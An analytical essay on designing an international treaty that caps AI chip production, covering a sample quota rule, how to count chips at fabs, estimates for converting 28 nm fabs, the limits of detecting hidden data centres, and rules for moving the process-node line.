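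A treaty could set the yearly quota in H100-equivalents instead of chips. Article II already defines one H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,840. Under such a quota, a designer would gain nothing by splitting a processor into ten, and faster designs would use up the quota sooner. But inspectors would still have to know which fabs to visit, so the treaty would also need a boundary of some kind.

### A sample rule

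These pieces fit together in a short text. The version below has a 16 nm line.

1. A fab is covered if it makes logic chips with non-planar transistors.
2. The unit of control is the finished package. Its TPP is the sum over all its dies, including any from fabs that are not covered.
3. A package counts against the quota, at its TPP, if its TPP is 4,800 or more or if it contains DRAM that supplies more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre.
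4. Any other package counts against a separate consumer allowance if its TPP is 1,600 or more or its performance density is 6 or more.
5. A package is free, with no disclosure, if its die area multiplied by the density of the process gives fewer than 5 billion transistors.
6. For every larger package, the designer files its TPP. Until then the fab must count the package as if each square millimetre were as fast as an H100's.

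For a 7 nm line, clause 1 would instead cover logic processes whose gate and wire spacings multiply to 3,000 nm² or less. Here is how five of the chips come out:

| | 16 nm line | 7 nm line | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | Quota | Uncapped | Its memory, under clause 3 |
| Groq's first chip | Quota | Uncapped | TPP of 6,000, under clause 3 |
| Nvidia A40 | Consumer allowance | Consumer allowance | TPP of 2,400, under clause 4 |
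| Nvidia RTX 5080 | Consumer allowance | Consumer allowance | TPP of 3,600, under clause 4 |
| Apple A17 Pro | Free, after a filing | Free, after a filing | TPP of 280, under clause 6 |

The results for the V100 and Groq's chip depend entirely on where the line is, while the phone processor passes under either version. The A40 is grouped with the gaming cards, which is fair because it contains a gaming processor and the rule doesn't consider how Nvidia sold it.

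Counting by TPP limits the effect of errors. Fujitsu's A64FX, a supercomputer processor with HBM, would fall under clause 3 by accident, but its TPP is about 216, so each one would use 1.4% as much of the quota as an H100. The A17 Pro shows the purpose of clause 6. If Apple didn't file the chip's TPP, its 104 mm² die would count as a TPP of about 2,000 and use up the consumer allowance, so Apple has a strong reason to file it.

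The consumer allowance is the most debatable part of the rule. If companies sell 30 million gaming cards a year with an average TPP of 2,000, they add about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the AI compute likely to be added in 2026. A regulator who wants to slow frontier AI development could accept that, because nobody has shown that scattered gaming cards can train a frontier model. A regulator who wants to prevent 10^24 FLOP training runs would have to abolish the allowance or track large purchases of cards.

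Two of the numbers would need early attention. The 4,800 threshold would put top gaming cards, and possibly the computers in new self-driving cars, into the main quota, though the chip test is meant to spare both. Exempting chips soldered into a vehicle's control unit would fix the problem for cars at little risk, since removing the chips to build a cluster would be slow and expensive. The 5-billion-transistor limit in clause 5 leaves a small loophole, because a designer could split an H100 into about thirty pieces without HBM and file nothing. Each piece would measure about 27 mm² and hold 4.6 billion transistors even at 170 million per square millimetre, a high estimate for the 5 nm class. Each would also need its own memory, package and network link, so the result would be a poor computer. But a 10^24 run would take only about 10,000 of these pieces, so a treaty meant to cover runs of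 that size would have to set the limit lower and accept more paperwork from makers of small chips.

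## Checking uncapped fabs and moving the line

Under a rule like this one, inspectors would confirm that the AI chips leaving capped fabs stay within the quota and that the owners of uncapped fabs have not started running a capped process.

### Counting chips at a capped fab

Most of the methods already exist in nuclear arms control, and Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors could apply them to AI chips. The owner would declare every chipmaking machine. Inspectors would attach instruments to the machines, or to their power supply, to record how much they run, and would compare the fab's purchases of materials with its declared output. They would also check the building against its floor plan, watch the gates round the clock, and be able to demand visits to any other site they suspect. Baker presents this to show that proven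 methods could work, and doesn't recommend it as policy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, also suggests that inspectors could establish how many chips a fab makes and what kind, with continuous monitoring where visits aren't enough.

Checking what left the factory worked well for missiles. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 INF Treaty, which let US and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile plants for thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much harder to spot because one carrier holds 25 wafers, and 24 wafers of A100-class chips are enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. At a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, that is 0.12% of monthly output, so inspectors would have to count wafers to within about one part in a thousand to notice the loss. A run the size of Grok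 4's would take about 12,000 wafers, or 60% of monthly output, which inspectors would notice even with a rough count.

Yield adds a larger uncertainty. A wafer holds about 63 dies of this size, so an error of ten percentage points in the declared yield changes the estimated output by about six chips a wafer. Over 20,000 wafers a month, that comes to about 126,000 chips, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to count the dies that fail as well as those that pass. For finished chips, Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The same rule could apply to dies when the fab tests them.

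A quota is harder to check than a ban. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to detecting the construction of new fabs or verifying that a fab has shut down, but they think inspections of working fabs still need significant effort before they are ready to use. Fab staff can provide some of the information that instruments miss. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work for many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production.

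Inspecting fabs in Taiwan also has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects civilian nuclear sites there under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### How many sites each line covers

No public list sorts fabs by node, so the number of sites has to be estimated from capacity. SEMI's forecasts imply capacity of about 9.7 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026 (8.5 million × 1.07²), or about 23,000 for each of the 424 fabs and lines that SEMI tracks. Many of those are small pilot lines, so a typical production fab is probably larger. The table uses a range of 23,000 to 50,000 wafers a month per fab.

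The table also estimates how much capacity each line covers. A 7 nm line covers about 1 million wafers a month. At Khan and Mann's wafer price, TSMC's 7 nm revenue implies at most 170,000 wafers a month, and SMIC makes 20,000 to 35,000. Samsung and Intel publish no figure, so the table assumes 200,000 to 400,000 for the whole industry at 7 and 6 nm and subtracts that from the 1 million to get the capacity a 5 nm line covers. For the 16 nm class, it assumes that all other companies together make as many wafers as TSMC, which makes 80,000 to 220,000 a month.

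| | 5 nm line | 7 nm line | 16 nm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped capacity (wafers a month) | 600,000 to 800,000 | 1 million | 1.2 to 1.4 million |
| Capped fabs | 12 to 35 | 20 to 43 | 23 to 63 |
| Uncapped fabs most able to convert | 7 nm | 16 nm class | 20 to 28 nm |

Moving the line from 7 nm to 16 nm adds between 3 and 19 fabs. These rough estimates agree with the few published counts. Barnett and colleagues put the number of highly advanced fabs at "dozens". Scher and colleagues say most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably runs at only two or three plants, but a 5 nm line would also cover 3 nm and 2 nm fabs and other companies' fabs.

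The number of sites is manageable wherever the process-node line is drawn. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, while SEMI's list has 424 fabs and production lines. Access is a bigger problem, because a fab contains the trade secrets of hundreds of customers.

Uncapped fabs need much lighter checks than capped ones. Once or twice a year, each could declare its processes and machines and supply a few finished chips for a laboratory to slice. Fabs with water-immersion DUV machines matter most. ASML ships about 90% of these machines, so its sales records would give a list of most of these fabs. The machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML's engineers often do this on site, so they already visit many of the fabs that could convert to capped processes. The list would become less complete as China built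 its own machines, and SMIC is already testing a Chinese-built one.

Capped and uncapped production can share a site. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a 2024 article by Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala for the research firm SemiAnalysis, criticised American export controls for treating connected or neighbouring buildings as separate fabs. A treaty should count everything on one site as a single fab, even if different companies own the buildings.

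### Converting a 28 nm fab

The same immersion machine can print a 28 nm chip in single passes and a 7 nm chip in several, so an uncapped fab already owns some of the equipment it would need to make capped chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, provides the best recent evidence on how far a fab can take this approach, and argues for tighter export controls on these machines.

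Fedasiuk and Torres start from ASML's sales in 2024. The company shipped 129 immersion machines of the relevant type, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales, so they probably received about 90. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, which gives a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes a year per machine. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs therefore use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, and that one year's purchases could support "several million" 7 nm class wafers.

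That figure is a ceiling. Repeating twelve steps adds 12 to 36 passes, for a total of 92 to 116 a wafer. Ninety machines running without a break could make 216 million passes a year, enough for:

216 million ÷ 116 ≈ 1.9 million wafers, or 216 million ÷ 92 ≈ 2.3 million

Using cheaper machines to print the coarser layers would raise the true ceiling, while stops for repairs and adjustment would lower it. Even 1.9 million wafers a year is about 155,000 a month, more than four times SMIC's likely output at 7 nm. So lithography is probably not what limits SMIC today. Most of the new machines presumably make 28 nm chips or memory, and the other equipment for 7 nm is also scarce.

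Huawei's needs are small compared with that ceiling. It aims for 1.6 million AI processor dies in 2026. If the dies were as large as an H100's and only 20% of them worked, it would need about 127,000 wafers, or 10,600 a month.

The evidence on cost and yield concerns SMIC's 5 nm process, and a converted 28 nm fab might do better or worse. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that this process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost applies to each wafer, Khan and Mann's wafer cost rises from $16,988 to about $24,600. With 12 or 13 working dies on the wafer instead of 44, each die costs about $2,000 instead of under $400. That would ruin a company selling in an open market, but under a cap, a $2,000 die is still cheap if an H100 sells for $30,000 or more.

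Conversion also lowers a fab's wafer output. A 28 nm chip takes roughly 45 lithography steps, and a 7 nm chip takes about 2 to 2.5 times as many. If lithography were the limit, a fab making 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm could make only 16,000 to 20,000 at 7 nm. Those would supply about 220,000 to 270,000 H100-equivalents a month at 70% yield, or 60,000 to 80,000 at 20% yield. The unconverted fab could in theory supply 40,000 to 100,000 with 28 nm AI chips, if someone designed a good one. So a badly run conversion might add nothing, while a good one could multiply the fab's AI compute by two to seven.

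### How long conversion takes and what it looks like

No source gives a time for converting a 28 nm fab to 7 nm, so this estimate adds up the stages. A 28 nm fab has immersion machines but lacks much of the equipment for etching fins, depositing very thin layers and checking that repeated passes line up. Ordering and installing that equipment would take perhaps 6 to 12 months. The fab would then need several rounds of trial wafers. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so three or four rounds take 9 to 12 months, some of which could overlap with installation. The total is about one to two years. SMIC's stored equipment could shorten the first stage.

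That estimate applies only to a company that already runs the process elsewhere, which at 7 nm means TSMC, Samsung, Intel or SMIC. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in 2019 and was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, so a capable company took about three years to make that step for the first time. For a company with neither process, a better guide is the five to seven years that TSMC's chairman gives for developing a new process and reaching volume production. Converting a 28 nm fab to the 16 nm class takes fewer extra passes, and more owners could do it, including GlobalFoundries. Setting the line at 16 nm would therefore mean watching more potential violators, but each converted wafer would supply less than half as much compute as a 7 nm one.

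A conversion this long leaves many traces. The owner orders etching and deposition machines that a 28 nm process doesn't need. Output falls while engineers refit the lines, and afterward the fab uses more light-sensitive chemical per wafer and more masks per design. Slicing open finished chips would show whether the fab had converted.

Inspectors could use scanner logs to work out the number of exposures per finished wafer, which is about 45 at 28 nm and 92 to 116 at 7 nm. If a 28 nm fab moved 5% of its wafers to 7 nm, its average would rise from 45 to about 48. Inspectors could spot that if the fab's other products stayed much the same, but the 24 wafers for a 10^24 run would not noticeably change the average.

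Converting a fab takes at least a year, so two visits a year and a quarterly declaration would probably reveal a conversion before the fab reached volume production. Surprise matters less than it does at nuclear sites, because a fab owner can't remove a row of lithography machines in a day. States that accept the IAEA's stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, give inspectors access to declared nuclear sites on two hours' notice instead of 24.

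Undeclared fabs are a different problem, and the nuclear record on finding undeclared sites is mixed. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems. But the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of secret sites mainly from intelligence services. A chip treaty would also depend on intelligence services to find an undeclared fab.

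### Hidden data centres and the choice of line

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well such controls work as the compute needed for a violation falls. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations on monitored chips, preventing new chips from going unmonitored, and finding chips that are already hidden. Fab controls address the second problem. They become less effective as the amount of compute needed falls, but the search for hidden data centres fails first, because even a small fab is larger and easier to find than the data centre that would use its chips.

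Detection starts to fail below about 10 MW, the power of a data centre with roughly 10,000 H100s. Above that size, a data centre needs large cooling plants that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10 MW limit on a single open study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, while deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out gaming cards and other consumer chips.

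Whether this argument favours a line at an older node depends on whether slower chips would force a violator to build something visible. The table gives the power needed for a 100-day run on the best chip that each line leaves uncapped, plus 50% for cooling and other equipment. The 10^24 limit is MIRI's, and the 10^25 limit comes from Al Ramiah and colleagues. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their limits at 10^27.

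| Size of run (FLOP) | H100, for comparison | 5 nm line (A100) | 7 nm line (V100) | 16 nm line (hypothetical 28 nm chip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.35 MW | 0.6 MW | 1.2 MW | 2.6 MW |
| 10^25 | 3.5 MW | 6.4 MW | 12 MW | 26 MW |
| 10^27 | 350 MW | 640 MW | 1,200 MW | 2,600 MW |

At 10^27, satellites would find the data centre wherever the line was set. At 10^24, they would probably miss it even if the violator were limited to 28 nm chips, unless those chips were as poor as the K80, in which case the data centre would draw about 11 MW before cooling. The line makes a difference only around 10^25, where a 7 nm line would make the data centre just detectable. But spreading the run over a year would cut the power draw by almost three-quarters and make the data centre undetectable again.

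Moving the line to an older node therefore does little to solve the detection problem, and tracking chips helps much more. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors only have to search for the chips that existed when the treaty began. This requires fabs to report and track their AI chips, but not to limit how many they make. A treaty could cap production at one node and also require tracking at older ones. MIRI's draft partly works this way, since it would have inspectors track all new AI chips and makes the production limit optional.

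No choice of line can limit chips that companies sold before the treaty. Of about 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. If those were all H100s, they could do about 3,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP at once. Checking how chips are used and rewarding people who report hidden ones would do more to address these chips than any change to the line.

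### When to move the line

A line that works in the treaty's first year may no longer work by its tenth, because designers could get more compute out of an uncapped node and companies could build more uncapped fabs. Both changes would increase a single measure, the AI compute that uncapped fabs supply in a year.

A treaty could require a review whenever this number passed a set share of the world's yearly additions, such as 10 per cent, which is arbitrary but convenient. Without a cap, the world would add about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the trigger would be 3.5 million. A cap that halved the additions would also halve the trigger.

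| Line | Best uncapped chip | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers a month that would reach the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | A100-class | 14 | 21,000 |
| 7 nm | V100-class | 6 | 49,000 |
| 7 nm | G5, if it works as simulated | 26 | 11,000 |
| 16 nm | Adapted V100 at 28 nm | 1 to 2.5 | 117,000 to 290,000 |

A 5 nm line would be close to its trigger from the first day, since SMIC already makes 20,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, although phone processors take some of them. A 7 nm line would have a comfortable margin with today's designs but almost none with G5. A 16 nm line would have the widest margin, and a single new design is unlikely to use it up.

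A third possible reason for moving the line, a lower treaty limit on training runs, is a poor one. If the limit fell from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, a violator would need 265 V100s, or six wafers, and none of the three lines would stop that. The sensible response is to track uncapped chips more closely.

### Who decides

MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the FLOP thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any Council member can veto it. This power doesn't extend to the rules on chip production. That is reasonable, because a fab takes a year or more to convert, so thirty days make little difference.

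The veto is the bigger difficulty. If China had built new 14 nm fabs, it would have reason to block a move from 7 nm to 16 nm, and the United States would have reason to block a move that brought inspectors to more American plants. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing on the trigger and the next line in advance, so that the line moves automatically unless the whole Council votes to stop it. Governments dislike binding themselves like this, but they might accept it when the treaty begins, before anyone knows whose fabs the first move will affect.

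An American proposal from August 2025 shows how a regular revision might work. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to adopt a "rolling technical threshold" for selling AI chips to China (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The current rules compare chips with the American frontier. Under his proposal, the United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best that China could make in commercial quantities. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security would update the limit from a yearly intelligence assessment, based on total processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. The proposal would also cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's, because limits on individual chips can't prevent what Moolenaar calls "death by a thousand sub-threshold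 chips".

The proposal governs sales, not fabs, but two parts of it would suit a production cap. It ties the limit to a measured capability instead of a node name, and it adds a ceiling on total compute in case the per-chip limit fails. Its weak point is the measurement. Moolenaar cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in China in 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres cite reported shipments of 800,000, mostly with dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions. Both figures could be right, but they would lead to very different thresholds. A treaty could not leave the choice between them to one country's intelligence services. Inspectors' counts would be a better basis because they would record where each die came from.

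### Lessons from American export controls

The United States has revised its chip controls several times since October 2022, and its experience shows that a change of definition can exempt a fab by accident. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2022 rules covered a memory process at the Chinese company CXMT, but a new method of calculation in 2023 put the same process outside them. Before adopting a new definition, a treaty body should publish lists of the fabs it would add and drop.

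The other is slow or expected change, which encourages buyers to stock up. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to a wider range of immersion machines until September 2024, about two years after the first American rules. Fedasiuk and Torres say that Chinese companies used the gap to buy many of them. Patel and colleagues also describe a surge in sales of chipmaking equipment as Chinese buyers anticipated further restrictions. So when a line moves, restrictions on new equipment should take effect on the day of the announcement, even if fabs get longer to adjust their production.

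The same record suggests that changes to the rules need not stop investment. Patel and colleagues report that American equipment makers' revenue stayed near its record in the two years after the first controls, and that Lam Research recovered within about a year of losing its largest Chinese memory customer. This is only moderately good evidence, because Chinese state money paid for many of the purchases, some companies were buying early, and Patel and colleagues were arguing for tougher controls. The figures also cover equipment sellers, not fab owners, who have to live with the rules for decades.

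### A fixed line or a moving one

If the line were fixed, investors would know exactly which nodes to build. Suppose it stayed at 7 nm and someone built 100,000 wafers a month of new 16 nm class capacity. At Khan and Mann's initial investment of $11,220 per wafer of yearly capacity, this would cost about $13.5 billion. If AI developers paid $1,000 for each V100-class die, the fabs would take in about $53 billion a year, compared with under $5 billion at ordinary 16 nm prices. At the AI price, sales would cover the investment in about three months, before running costs. A limit on HBM would weaken this incentive by making the dies harder to use, but it wouldn't remove it, because designers can bond ordinary memory to the processor.

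The prospect of a move changes that calculation. A new fab takes two years or more to build. If the line could move within a year of the trigger, an investor counting on scarcity prices might get only a few months of them, or none. This deters investors only if they believe the line will move, which is another reason to make the move automatic.

Ordinary investors have less to fear, as long as the cap counts only AI chips. A fab in Japan or Germany that makes radar chips could keep making them after the line moved to 16 nm. Its owner would lose the option of selling AI chips freely and would have to accept inspections. TSMC makes about 12,700 products on roughly 1.5 million wafers a month, so a fab with 40,000 wafers a month might handle about 340 designs. Checking them all at $100,000 each would cost $34 million, about 0.6% of the $5.4 billion needed to build the fab. Fear for trade secrets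 could well deter investors more than that cost. But if the cap counted every wafer, moving the line would cut the fab's main business, and investors would have good reason to stay away.

A moving line is therefore better for a treaty meant to last ten years, as long as the line moves rarely and by a published rule. A fixed line would be enough for a quota lasting two or three years, because few new fabs could open in time to exploit it.

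The treaty also has to specify what happens to fabs that a move brings under the cap. Exempting them would protect the capacity that prompted the move, but closing them would punish makers of ordinary chips. A chip treaty could require much less than past arms treaties did. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its members scrap dozens of warships, and the first START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. A newly covered fab would only have to stop making AI chips until inspectors could monitor it, as MIRI's draft already requires, and could continue all its other production.

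The fab would then need quota, which the treaty could allocate according to its past output of AI chips. If the treaty used output from the year before the line moved, owners who expected the move would raise production to claim a larger share. The treaty could avoid this by using output from a year before owners could foresee the trigger, or by giving newly covered fabs no share and letting them buy quota from others.
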